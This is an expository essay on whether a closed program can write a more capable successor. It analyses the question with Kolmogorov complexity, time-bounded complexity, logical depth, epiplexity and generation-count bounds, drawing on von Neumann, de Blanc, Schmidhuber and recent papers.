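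The premise does hold for a demanding sense of "better", in which a predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. For any predictor P that always gives an answer, a program of K(P) + O(1) bits can generate a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what P predicts, so P gets every bit wrong. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n − O(1). So a closed parent can't write a successor that learns all sequences up to a complexity much higher than the parent's. But a program can become much better at predicting the sequences it actually meets without learning all the others.

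#### Is the parent the shortest program at its level?

One commenter objects that K(p₁) is the length of the shortest description of one particular program, not of the shortest program with the same level of intelligence. Others defend the argument by reading it as assuming that p₁ is the shortest program whose prediction error is at most some amount ℓ₁. Commenters call the set of such programs a frontier.

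Under this assumption, most of the premise about better predictors holds. Let M(ℓ) be the length of the shortest program with an error of at most ℓ. Any program that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one, so M can only stay the same or grow as ℓ falls. Let p₂ have an error ℓ₂ that is smaller than ℓ₁, the error of p₁. A program that decompresses and runs p₂ has the same error as p₂ and a length of K(p₂) + O(1) bits, so K(p₂) is at least M(ℓ₂) minus a constant. Since M(ℓ₂) is at least M(ℓ₁), the length of p₁, the better predictor is at least as complex as p₁, up to a constant.

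This is still not a contradiction. Under the successor bound, K(p₂) is at most K(p₁) + c, and both statements are true if the two programs have about the same complexity. A parent on the frontier can't write a successor with error ℓ₂ if M(ℓ₂) exceeds M(ℓ₁) by more than a constant, but it may if a few extra bits are enough to reach ℓ₂. On this reading, the 2023 argument correctly rules out any improvement for which the shortest adequate program is substantially longer than the parent.

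For a parent that isn't on the frontier, the limit is much looser, because any closed parent p can write a successor with error ℓ only if

M(ℓ) ≤ K(p) + O(1).

Suppose that K(p) is 10 million bits, but a 1-million-bit program would predict equally well. The bound then permits any successor whose accuracy requires up to about 10 million bits, roughly 9 million more than p's accuracy requires. A commenter argues that an AI written by humans is unlikely to be on the frontier, where no shorter program predicts as well, and that its successor might not be either. Another doubts that the bound is a problem even for the shortest predictor, since that program could go through what we would call self-improvement while computing its predictions.

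Nobody could prove that the assumption holds for a large program. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin shows that a formal system with N bits of axioms can't prove that a specific string has complexity above N + c, where c is a constant. A proof that p₁ is the shortest program at its error level would also prove that K(p₁) is close to the length of p₁, because a much shorter description of p₁ would give a shorter program with the same error. So if p₁ is much longer than N bits, the system can't prove that p₁ is on the frontier.

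### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to study how a machine could reproduce itself, and his conclusion seems to contradict the successor bound. According to passages that Zhang and colleagues quote from Arthur Burks's 1966 edition of von Neumann's work, an automaton with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only simpler automata. Above that minimum, an automaton can build others that are equally or more complicated, and the process can become "explosive", with each generation more complex and more capable than the last.

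Von Neumann had no exact definition of what he called complication. He described it as "the potentiality to do things" and said he was thinking of how involved an object's purposive operations are, not the object itself. Kolmogorov complexity measures only how involved the object is. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits but performs no operations, while the perfect chess program from the first section has little complexity but performs very involved operations.

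In von Neumann's design, an automaton consists of machinery and a tape that holds a description. One part of the machinery builds whatever the tape describes, and another copies the tape into the new automaton. If the tape describes the machinery itself, the automaton reproduces. If the tape also describes a further device D that the parent doesn't have, the child gets D as a working part and can do things the parent couldn't. The child is more complicated in von Neumann's sense. But the parent's tape already contained the description of D, so the child's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the parent's (counting its tape) by at most a constant.

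His automata also take their parts from a practically unlimited supply. If the plan is regular, describing a much larger child takes very few extra bits. A row of a thousand copies of D requires one description of D and the number 1,000, which takes 20 bits in the code from the first section.

A program that consists of a print instruction and a stored text is a close parallel to the degenerative case, because it always prints something shorter than itself. If the text is another program of the same kind, each output has one fewer print instruction than the program that printed it, and the chain ends when none are left. A quine avoids this by using a stored description twice, once to build the rest of its text and once to copy the description itself.

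Zhang and colleagues suggest that the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton could measure the threshold, though they don't assume that Kolmogorov complexity defines a threshold for language models. On a universal machine this length is a small constant, because the copying routine in Kleene's construction is short and the same for every program. Any program that includes the routine can pass on its full complexity, but its successor can be at most c bits more complex, however far the program is above the threshold.

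## The view that the limit leaves most improvement untouched

On the opposing view, a closed program's successor can be at most c bits more complex than the program, but this limit doesn't matter much because a program can improve in many ways without becoming more complex. A successor can run faster than its parent, store results that the parent would have to compute, run as many copies at once, or leave out some of the parent's errors.

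Suppose a parent program sorts lists by comparing every item with every other item. A list of a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts each half and then merges them, takes about 20 million, and its program is only slightly longer. The parent doesn't need to contain merge sort to write a successor that uses it. It can check every pair of a program and a proof, shortest first, until it finds a valid proof that the program sorts correctly and faster than the parent does. The instructions for this search are part of the parent, so the successor stays within the bound.

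Stored results add just as little to K. The millionth prime is 15,485,863, so a table of the first million primes at 24 bits each fills 3 megabytes. A short program can print the table, so adding it to the parent raises K by at most 32 bits plus a constant. The successor can then use about 20 look-ups to check whether a number up to 15,485,863 is prime.

Removing errors can even lower K. Suppose the parent contains a multiplication table with a million entries, 100 of them wrong at random. An exact description of the parent must identify the wrong entries, which takes about 1,470 bits, and give their wrong values as well. The parent can recompute every product by repeated addition and write a successor with a correct table. A description of the successor doesn't need those bits.

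In the 2008 discussion on the SL4 mailing list, McCabe used the example of copies to argue that the theorem, which he accepted, has little significance for artificial general intelligence. A billion PCs, he wrote, probably have a K within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, but their usefulness and potential thinking capacity differ by much more. For identical PCs the difference in K is tiny, because "a billion copies of this" adds only 42 bits plus a constant. But if every PC holds different files, their combined K can be nearly a billion times that of one PC, so the argument depends on the machines being copies. The copies also need a task they can divide. Each can work on the part that matches its serial number, and a program can assign the numbers by counting.

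### A Go program after one game and after 10²⁰

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. One reply to Anton's 2023 argument compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The two have almost the same K, because their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. But the second is a better opponent for anyone who doesn't want to wait for 10²⁰ games of self-play.

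The number 10²⁰ takes 83 bits in the code from the first section, and fewer if written as a power. Playing that many games at a million per second would take about 3 million years. The program is closed only if its random choices during training come from a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed. The weights, the numbers that determine how the trained program plays, then depend only on the source code, the seed and the number of games.

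Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, regard AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. Its rules and learning algorithm have short descriptions, yet training produces megabytes of weights and superhuman play. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the system has learned almost nothing, which they think clearly misses the point. They attribute the problem to the assumption of unlimited computation, under which a description of the algorithm is as good as the result of running it for thousands of hours.

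### Complexity under a time limit

Time-bounded complexity makes this difference precise. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x within t steps. As t grows, Kᵗ(x) never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x).

A string can have a tiny K and a huge Kᵗ. Let n be 1,000,000 and t be 2¹⁰⁰, and consider the following program.

1. It runs every program shorter than n bits for t steps.
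2. It lists all the n-bit strings that these programs print.
3. It prints the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, that is not on the list.

The counting argument in the first section shows that such a string, x, exists. No program shorter than a million bits prints x within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so Kᵗ(x) is at least 1,000,000. But the procedure's only inputs are n, which takes 32 bits, and the exponent 100, which takes 15, so K(x) is at most 47 bits plus a constant.

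The procedure may need about 2^1,000,100 steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40,000 years for just 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Anyone without enough time to run the procedure can print x only with a program about as long as x.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, use this construction to show that, for any computable time limit, a constant fraction of the very simple strings of length n are almost incompressible within the limit. They print the (m+1)th missing string instead of the first, so each short number m gives a different string. Their proof gives a fraction of 2^−(c+1), where c is the number of bits that describe the procedure, so the fraction may be tiny. They also prove that another constant fraction is easy to print quickly, such as short numbers with zeros in front.

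A high Kᵗ doesn't make a program better, since a comment containing x is enough to raise Kᵗ to about a million bits.

### Charging for time

Kᵗ requires us to choose a time limit. Leonid Levin's measure Kt instead adds a charge for the time that a program uses:

Kt(x) = min over p of [|p| + log₂ t],

where p prints x in t steps. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives the motivation that a very short program isn't practical if it runs for a million years before giving an answer. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Storing x gives a first estimate of B bits, and any program that does better must be shorter than B bits and finish in fewer than 2^B steps, so there are only finitely many cases to check.

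The logarithm of the running time matches how time and length trade off in a search. Suppose a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of its steps. The first section showed that these shares add up to at most 1. A program that needs t steps finishes when the total reaches 2ˡ · t, whose logarithm is l + log₂ t. So, ignoring the steps spent switching between programs, the search first prints x after 2^Kt(x) steps, and each extra bit of Kt doubles the length of the search.

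Now let a closed parent p have length L and print its successor q after T steps. Since p is itself a program that prints q, it is one of the candidates in the minimum, and therefore

Kt(q) ≤ L + log₂ T + O(1).

If p is written in a language other than the universal machine's, the constant covers an interpreter. The interpreter adds its own length, plus the logarithm of the slowdown if it slows p by a constant factor. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that the slowdown can also grow in proportion to log T. For 2⁴⁰ steps, that slowdown would add about 5 bits.

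L has to be the length of p, because a shorter description of p may take very long to unpack. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) uses K(input) + K(program) + log(time) as the limit, which is safe only if the time includes reconstructing the input and the program from their shortest descriptions. One can avoid the problem by comparing the Kt of both programs. If a program d of l bits prints p in t steps, then "run d, then run what it prints" produces q in about t + T steps. Since log₂(t + T) is at most log₂ t + log₂(T + 1),

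Kt(q) ≤ Kt(p) + log₂(T + 1) + O(1).

A run of 2⁴⁰ steps, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second, can raise Kt by at most about 40 bits. At 10¹⁸ steps per second, the limit is about 85 bits for a year and 115 for a billion years. The bits measure work on a logarithmic scale, so this limit on self-improvement is less severe than it looks. A successor with 40 more bits of Kt may save its recipient a search a trillion times as long.

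A parent can use nearly all of this allowance. No program can compute the first n-bit string whose K is at least n (see the second section). With Kt in place of K, the string can be computed by running each program of l < n bits for 2ⁿ⁻ˡ steps, which takes about 2ⁿ steps in total, apart from bookkeeping. A program of K(n) + O(1) bits can therefore print a string with a Kt of at least n in little more than 2ⁿ steps.

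### Logical depth

Kt combines length and time into one number. The physicist Charles Bennett kept them separate, defining a string's logical depth as the time its shortest program takes to print it. To make the measure more stable, he allowed programs up to s bits longer than the shortest one. According to a passage quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), depth should reflect the work needed to expose a string's "buried redundancy".

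A string of a million coin tosses is shallow, because a program that stores and prints it runs quickly and is almost as short as any that produces it. The string x above is extremely deep, because even programs hundreds of thousands of bits longer than its shortest one need more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) describes a similar algorithm by Bennett, which produces n-bit strings that have depth T even when programs may be about n − K(T) bits longer than the shortest.

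Depth rises when a program spends a long time computing something and then keeps the result, as AlphaZero does with its weights. Bennett's post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) says that a deep object contains evidence of a nontrivial history, because its minimal program is its most plausible explanation and that program's running time is the number of steps in the history. *Organized Complexity* (2016) argues that K can't measure the value of information, since a program that needs a random string would work equally well with a different random string.

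Depth has its own limit, the slow growth law. According to *Feasible Depth*, no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one, so a shallow parent has to compute for a long time to produce a deep successor. We can't confirm that AlphaZero's weights are deep, though, because nobody knows the shortest program that produces them, and there may be an undiscovered way to produce them quickly.

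### Could the parent already do it?

With unlimited time, the parent could already do whatever its successor does, because it can write q, run q on the question and return the answer. The previous section used this program to show that the successor's behaviour is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the parent's. Defenders of the limit can correctly make this point, but it doesn't account for running time.

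Suppose that writing q takes 2⁴⁰ steps and that q answers a question in 2²⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, q answers in a millisecond, while a parent that has to write q first takes 18 minutes. For a million questions, a parent that starts from scratch each time needs about 35 years. Writing q once and using it for all the questions takes about 36 minutes. The parent could be just as fast by keeping q after the first question, but a program that builds and keeps q has already improved itself in the sense meant by those who hold the opposing view.

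The unlimited-time standard also has implausible consequences. It implies that there is no room for improvement in chess, because the short program from the first section plays perfectly by searching every line of play. It also implies that mathematicians cannot make progress by deriving theorems from known axioms, because a short program that lists all proofs would eventually reach each theorem. The standard ignores deadlines, but someone who needs a move within a minute has a good reason to prefer the trained AlphaZero to the code that could train it.

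The reply does hold for facts that no amount of computing can recover from the parent's text. If you toss a coin and hide the result, a program can't learn it by writing a more intelligent successor, as the AlphaZero comparison's author grants. A successor is also subject to the previous section's limit on solving the halting problem, however much faster than its parent it runs.

### Information present and information usable

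Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish between the information that data contain and the information that a procedure with a limited budget can get out of them. In their example, a row of n cells contains a single 1, whose position M is equally likely to be any of the n. The row determines M completely, so it contains log₂ n bits about M. A learner that can inspect only b cells finds the 1 with probability b/n. Otherwise, n − b positions remain possible. On average, it therefore learns

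log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits.

In a row of 1,024 cells containing a single 1, inspecting one cell gives, on average, about 0.01 bits of information about where the 1 is. Inspecting 512 cells gives 5.5 bits, and inspecting 1,023 gives all 10, because if the 1 isn't in any of those it must be in the last cell. The row doesn't change as cells are inspected.

More generally, they define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a budget can extract about an unknown mechanism from the evidence. It never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the information in the evidence. They point out that a short program can describe an endless series of ever larger searches, but this doesn't make the result of a search available before someone has run it. Zenil and colleagues are sceptical of an approaching singularity, and they argue that models trained to imitate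 their own output need outside correction to improve. But they don't base these views on the information bound, which they say can't be used to choose between methods that all obey it.

The idea that computing can make information usable is older. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans but are of no use until someone decrypts them. The paper concludes that computation can "create usable information". This is consistent with the classical theorems, under which the messages contain that information from the start.

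Finzi and colleagues also separate this information into structure and noise. They consider programs that can assign a probability to any string within T steps, and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the average number of encoding bits is the data's time-bounded entropy.

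The sum of the two obeys a version of the inequality that also counts the difficulty of undoing a function. Suppose a reversible function g turns data X into Y. One can find the probability of a particular y by undoing g and looking up the probability of the result under a model of X. This adds the length of a program for undoing g and the time it takes to run. In the second section, undoing a function never required more than a constant number of extra bits, because one could try all inputs. A time limit can rule out that search, and then the information in Y may be much higher than in X.

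A pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator that stretches k random bits to n raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits for an observer limited to polynomial time. For the generator in the second section, which expanded 1,000 coin tosses into a billion bits, the increase would be almost a billion bits. Kᵗ hardly rises, because the generator and the seed form a short, fast program. The entropy is high because the observer must predict the output without the seed. But almost none of the increase is epiplexity, so the generator has created noise and practically no structure. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved.

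They trained language models to predict the result of running three simple rules for 48 rounds on a row of 64 cells. Each rule sets a cell to 0 or 1 based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. For rule 15, the models soon predicted the outcome almost perfectly, which left little to learn. For rule 30, they made no progress and could not distinguish the output from noise. For rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the output's epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost equally short and do the same amount of work, so neither K nor running time predicts how much learnable structure they produce.

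These measurements are estimates based on neural network training, and Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on a particular task. Their proofs establish much less than the experiments suggest. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to undo), they prove that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. They describe this as a very modest amount of structure. For a billion bits of data, the logarithm is about 30, whereas AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes.

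## The generation number

The constant c in the successor bound, K(q) ≤ K(p) + c, can't be zero, because a machine can copy itself and raise its model number by one each time. Peter de Blanc posted this counterexample to the SL4 mailing list in June 2008, a week after Mahoney started the discussion there, and McCabe quoted it in full. De Blanc proved that some machine in this sequence prints a successor more complex than itself.

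1. No two machines in the line have the same model number, so the line contains infinitely many different machines.
2. Let k be the complexity of the first machine. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of k or less.
3. Some machine in the line must therefore have a complexity above k. Let N be the number of the earliest one.
4. Machine N − 1 has a complexity of at most k, and it prints machine N.

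The proof is consistent with the successor bound, since machine N exceeds machine N − 1 by at least one bit and at most c bits.

De Blanc's argument doesn't specify N, but fewer than 2^(k+1) strings have a complexity of k or less, so N is at most 2^(k+1). For a 10,000-bit machine, this guarantees a rise in complexity only by generation 2^10,001. But a line of machines that gains even one bit now and then might gain a great deal in the long run, so the bound for a single step doesn't determine how much a long chain can gain.

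### Many generations at once

Let p₀ be a closed program that prints p₁, which prints p₂, and so on. Applying the successor bound n times gives K(p_n) ≤ K(p₀) + cn. This bound is correct but much too loose, because one program can produce the nth generation directly.

1. It runs a shortest program for p₀ and obtains the text of p₀.
2. It runs a shortest program for the number n.
3. It runs p₀, then the program that p₀ printed, and so on, until it has done this n times. It prints the last text.

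Both shortest programs are self-delimiting, so they join without a marker, and

K(p_n) ≤ K(p₀) + K(n) + O(1).

The instructions for running a program and counting the runs are the same for every p₀ and n, so the bound includes their length only once. Applying the one-step bound repeatedly adds that length again in every generation. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues derive the same inequality for any system that changes by a computable rule, with the number of time steps in place of n and the complexity of the rule as an extra term.

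The third section described a universal machine on which c is 1. Even on that machine, the repeated bound allows a million extra bits after a million generations. The new bound allows about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant. Without the constant, that is about 29 bits for n = 10⁶ and about 282 bits for n = 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A chain that had produced a generation every nanosecond since the Big Bang would be near generation 4 × 10²⁶, where the same formula gives about 101 bits. If c is 1 and the other constant is several hundred bits, the repeated bound can be tighter only in the first few hundred generations.

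The bound also sets a minimum chain length for a given gain in complexity. Suppose p_n is 1,000 bits more complex than p₀, a gain equal to the information in 125 random bytes. If the additive constants total 300 bits, K(n) must be at least 700 bits, so n must be more than 10²⁰⁴.

### Whether the growth happens

An upper bound doesn't show that complexity ever rises this much. For a lower bound, suppose that all the programs in the chain are different. Anyone who has p₀ and p_n can find n by running the chain from p₀ and counting until p_n appears. Therefore

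K(p_n) ≥ K(n|p₀) − O(1).

At least half of the numbers n below 2ᵐ satisfy K(n|p₀) ≥ m − 1, by the counting argument in the first section. So at least half of the first 2ᵐ generations have complexity at least m − O(1), and logarithmic growth does occur.

The chain's complexity can keep growing only if all the programs differ. If de Blanc's machine stored its model number in 32 bits, the number would return to zero after 4,294,967,296 generations, and the chain would then repeat itself.

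K(p₀) doesn't appear in the lower bound, because a chain can discard what its first program contained. Suppose p₀ includes a comment of a million coin tosses, its successor omits the comment, and the later generations only count. They are then much simpler than p₀ until the count itself becomes extremely complex. De Blanc's machines discard nothing. The text of each one shows both the original machine and the model number, so K(p_n) = K(p₀, n) + O(1). By the exact formula for pairs,

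K(p_n) = K(p₀) + K(n | p₀, K(p₀)) + O(1).

For most n, nearly every bit of the model number therefore adds to the complexity of the original machine. With a constant of 300 bits, this guarantees a rise in complexity by generation 2³⁰². For a 10,000-bit machine, counting alone guaranteed a rise only by generation 2^10,001.

Complexity grows unevenly with the generation number. The machine at generation 2^1,000,000 is at most 32 bits more complex than the first, plus a constant, because the exponent is enough to describe its generation number. Most machines with 100-digit generation numbers are more than 300 bits more complex than the first, up to a constant.

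Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a matching result for their systems. If t is the first time at which a system reaches a state, the complexity of that state differs from K(t) by at most a constant that depends on the system and its starting state. For a 10-million-bit starting program, this constant can be about 10 million bits, so the theorem is uninformative until K(t) is larger than that. Measuring complexity relative to p₀ avoids this problem. Given p₀, one can compute p_n from n and, if all the programs differ, n from p_n. In that case, p_n and n have the same complexity given p₀, up to a constant that doesn't depend on p₀.

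They expect the objection that logarithmic growth is too slow to matter. They reply that one second in the real world may correspond to exponentially many steps of the model, and the logarithm of an exponential is large. But if a computable function h converts seconds into steps, the number of steps has a complexity of at most K(seconds) + K(h) + O(1), so the growth is still slow. They add a similar caveat.

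This kind of growth also doesn't indicate improvement, since a higher model number doesn't change what the machine does. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues note that a trivial system that prints all strings in order also reaches ever higher complexity, so they turn to other measures, such as logical depth, under which random strings count as simple.

According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney later proved that the nth program in a self-improving sequence has complexity O(log n). Yampolskiy concludes that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. This follows only if we measure knowledge by complexity.

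### When the number costs nothing

The K(n) term is needed to specify an arbitrary stopping point in the chain. Suppose instead that every program prints a successor except the last, which prints nothing. The instruction "run p₀ and its successors until one prints nothing" then identifies the last program, so its complexity is at most K(p₀) + O(1), whether it is the tenth generation or the 10⁸⁰th. The same reasoning applies to running times. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues note that the number of steps a program takes before it halts is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the program.

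More generally, let T be a computable test that gives a yes or no answer for every program in the chain, and let p_n be the first program that passes. One can find p_n by running the chain and testing each generation, so

K(p_n) ≤ K(p₀) + K(T) + O(1),

however large n is. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues apply this idea to a simulated organism that adapts to its environment. They count it as adapted if a short program can work out the environment from the organism's state. If an algorithm can decide when the organism has adapted for good, the time at which this happens is at most about as complex as the algorithm, the system, the starting state and the environment together.

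Writing the generation number into the test saves no description length. For example, "Is this generation 48,151,623?" is a computable test, but its description includes the number.

Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. If a test of chess-playing strength takes 5,000 bits to describe and the first program to pass is near generation 1,000,000, the generation number is a much shorter description. The test saves bits only when n is enormously complex or when p₀ already contains the test. If p₀ uses the test to check its own successors, it contains the test, so the first descendant to pass is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p₀.

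None of this works if no algorithm can carry out the test. De Blanc's machine N is the first whose complexity exceeds k, and no algorithm can check that condition in general. A more extreme case uses the second section's search for the first string of length m with complexity at least m. Suppose each program in a chain carries the search's current guess as a comment and prints a successor with the next guess. The first program is short, because it needs only m and the search procedure. Yet the earliest generation with the correct string has a complexity of at least m − O(1). No algorithm can tell whether the comment will change again, so identifying that generation takes nearly m bits.

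### Picking one item from a long output

The cost of a generation number is a special case of the cost of picking an item from a list. If a closed program q prints the strings x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, then

K(x_i) ≤ K(q) + K(i) + O(1).

This limit can be strong for an item near the start of the list, but it becomes useless when the position is as hard to describe as the item. For example, if a list contains all million-bit strings in dictionary order, each string is its own position, counted from zero and written with a million binary digits.

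Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applies this to physics. He imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one computer. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so each universe eventually reaches every stage of its history. The code for this is very short, but code that prints only one universe is usually much longer, because almost all histories are incompressible. In Schmidhuber's view, even true noise in the laws of physics would add almost nothing to the length of the short program, because it computes every possible outcome of the noise, which adds information only to the description of a single history.

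Yudkowsky's example of the Earth, which takes more bits to specify than the universe that contains it, has the same structure. In *Complexity and Intelligence* he adds that if one also counts all the branches of quantum mechanics, finding the Earth would take about as much information as describing it directly by listing the positions of all its atoms. He also argues that a single mind in a simulated civilization could be vastly more complex than the whole civilization, which a 400-bit program generates, but the civilization would be far more powerful.

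The same accounting applies to a parent program that prints 1,024 candidate successors. If the parent chooses one by a test in its own code, the choice adds only a constant. If a person chooses, the choice can add up to 10 bits of outside input.

### A machine with a clock

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites any part of that code as soon as it proves that the rewrite would increase a given measure of utility. A variable called "time" holds the current step number in binary, and the hardware raises it by one at every step. A rewrite can replace the whole program, including the proof search, but it can't change this variable.

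The machine's state is a fixed function F of its previous state and of the environment. Some of Schmidhuber's tasks need no environment once the machine has started, such as proving or disproving as quickly as possible that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine is then closed, and its state s_t at step t satisfies

K(s_t) ≤ K(s₁) + K(F) + K(t) + O(1).

Anyone who has the state can read t from the clock, so K(s_t) is also at least K(t) − O(1). Like de Blanc's model number, the clock eventually raises the state's complexity above any fixed limit, even if the machine never rewrites its code.

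The software has a tighter limit. You can reproduce the program that results from the kth rewrite by running the machine from the start and counting rewrites, without specifying the number of steps, so the program's complexity is at most K(s₁) + K(F) + K(k) + O(1). Suppose the machine makes ten rewrites in about 10¹⁸ steps, which take just over 30 years at a billion steps per second. Describing the number of rewrites takes about 7 bits and describing the number of steps takes about 72, plus a constant in each case.

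### A theorem about lasting novelty

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) use a version of the n-generation bound to argue that a fixed, closed machine can't keep extending its own way of representing the world. They model such a machine as a series of formal systems F₀, F₁, F₂, …, each with its own language, axioms and rules of inference. They look at the history H_n, the list of all systems up to F_n, because a later system may well be simpler than an earlier one.

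Their central assumption is "persistent algorithmic novelty". For some positive constants b and γ and every n,

K(F_{n+1} | H_n) ≥ b + γ log₂ n.

Under this assumption, even someone who knows every earlier system needs at least this many bits to describe the next one. The logarithm compensates for the loss from adding the complexity of the history to that of the new system. The history therefore gains at least b bits per generation, so K(H_n) ≥ K(H₀) + bn.

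Now let the machine be closed, with a fixed starting state σ₀ and a fixed computable rule Θ for getting from one state to the next. A program that contains both can run the machine and print the whole history, so

K(H_n) ≤ K(Θ, σ₀) + 2 log₂ n + O(1).

Describing the full history takes about as few bits as describing its last entry, since the program has to compute every generation on the way. The assumption requires K(H_n) to grow at least in proportion to n, but its upper bound grows only like log₂ n, so no closed machine can satisfy the assumption forever. Hegelich and colleagues add that the conclusion follows from a much weaker assumption than steady novelty. K(H_n) − 2 log₂ n only has to grow without limit, which allows long stretches in which nothing new appears.

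The theorem holds, but it follows almost directly from its assumption. Anyone who has the history H_n can count the systems in it and, given Θ and σ₀, compute the next one. In a closed machine, K(F_{n+1} | H_n) is therefore at most K(Θ, σ₀) + O(1) for every n, which contradicts the assumption that it grows without limit. This argument is shorter than the original proof and avoids a weak step in it, because it doesn't add up the gains. The loss in that addition depends on the logarithm of the history's length, but the assumption allows for the logarithm of the number of generations. The two match only if the history doesn't get longer too quickly.

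The theorem also allows a closed machine to keep producing novelty for a long time. Suppose its starting state holds 10 million coin tosses, and each new formal system uses 100 that no earlier system has used. The history then gains about 100 bits per generation for 100,000 generations before the tosses run out.

Hegelich and colleagues argue that a new system can contain information that isn't computable from the history if it responds to signals that earlier systems ignored. They conclude that either the assumption fails in real systems or this novelty comes from outside the individual. They don't prove that any real system has such novelty, and they don't show that intelligence requires it. The faster sorting program and the table of primes in the previous section improve on their parents without it.

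They list four things, at least one of which must change over time to sustain novelty: the machine's language, its transition rules, the external information it receives, and its description of itself. Only changing the external information escapes the bound by itself. If a program changes its own language, rules or self-description in a computable way, the procedure for doing so is part of Θ, and the proof still applies. In their model, several successors may be acceptable at each step, and the missing information comes from the choice among them, which nothing in the machine determines.

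An obvious objection is that a short program can print every possible history, including those with persistent novelty. But finding one such history in the output takes at least about bn bits, which the short program doesn't contain.

Adding more machines doesn't help either. Hegelich and colleagues point out that a finite group of fixed, finite agents is a fixed machine, and without an outside memory it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. They propose a shared memory of unlimited size, which removes the need to repeat but not the logarithmic limit. If the memory starts empty and all the agents are closed programs that follow fixed rules, one program can simulate the whole group, and K(H_n) is at most the complexity of the group plus K(n) and a constant. Each agent can learn things from the others that it could not have computed alone, but the group as a whole gains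 no more than de Blanc's machine does by counting.

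## Random bits

A program that tosses coins while it runs can gain complexity much faster than a closed chain can by counting generations. Suppose the parent p reads a string r of m independent fair coin tosses and prints a successor q. The interpreter is now a function of two inputs, p and r, so the version of the inequality for several strings gives

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(r) + O(1).

Storing r takes m bits plus the bits needed to specify m, but those extra bits are unnecessary if p itself determines when to stop tossing. A machine can reconstruct p from its shortest description, run it, and supply the next bit of the tape as the result of each toss. The tape then needs no marker after r, so K(q) ≤ K(p) + m + O(1).

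By the counting argument in the first section, the chance that K(r) falls more than k bits short of m is below 2⁻ᵏ. To pass this complexity on, the parent only has to copy r into its successor, for example as a comment at the end of its own text. Anyone can read both p and r off such a successor, so the exact formula for pairs applies:

K(q) = K(p) + K(r | p, K(p)) + O(1).

The counting argument also applies to conditional complexity, so with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, q is at least m − k − O(1) bits more complex than p. If the constants total 300 bits, 1,320 tosses give a gain of at least 1,000 bits, except with probability below one in a million. With the same constants, a closed chain needs more than 10²⁰⁴ generations to gain that much. If each generation adds m tosses and keeps the earlier ones, complexity grows in proportion to the number of generations rather than to its logarithm.

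### The odds of one particular successor

Almost any tosses make the successor more complex, but a parent that needs one particular successor has to be lucky. For any text q, a randomised parent p without input prints q with probability at most

2^(−K(q|p) + O(1)).

This follows from the coding theorem, which Vereshchagin attributes to Gács and Levin. The theorem applies to any function f that, for each p, gives every string q a weight f(q, p) of zero or more, with a total of at most 1. An algorithm must also be able to approximate the weights from below, raising its estimates as it runs. For each such f, there is a constant c such that f(q, p) ≤ c · 2^(−K(q|p)) for all p and q.

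The proof turns weights into descriptions. Each time the estimate for q passes a power of two, 2⁻ⁿ, the procedure reserves a stretch of length 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ for q in the interval from 0 to 1. The stretches reserved for q add up to less than its weight, so the stretches for all strings fit. Each stretch contains a self-delimiting code word of n + 2 bits, written as a binary fraction, and anyone who has p can decode it by repeating the procedure until it reserves that stretch. A string of weight f thus has a description of at most log₂(1/f) + 3 bits, plus a constant. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, contains a proof of this kind.

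Let f(q, p) be the chance that p prints q and halts. For each p these chances add up to at most 1, because each run prints at most one successor. We can approximate them by running p on all sequences of tosses in parallel and adding 2⁻ˡ to the estimate for q whenever a run that has read l tosses prints q and halts. The coding theorem then gives the bound, with the same constant for every p and q.

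A closed program prints its successor with probability 1, so the bound implies that K(q|p) is at most a constant. This again gives K(q) ≤ K(p) + O(1). The limit on closed programs is therefore a special case of the probability bound.

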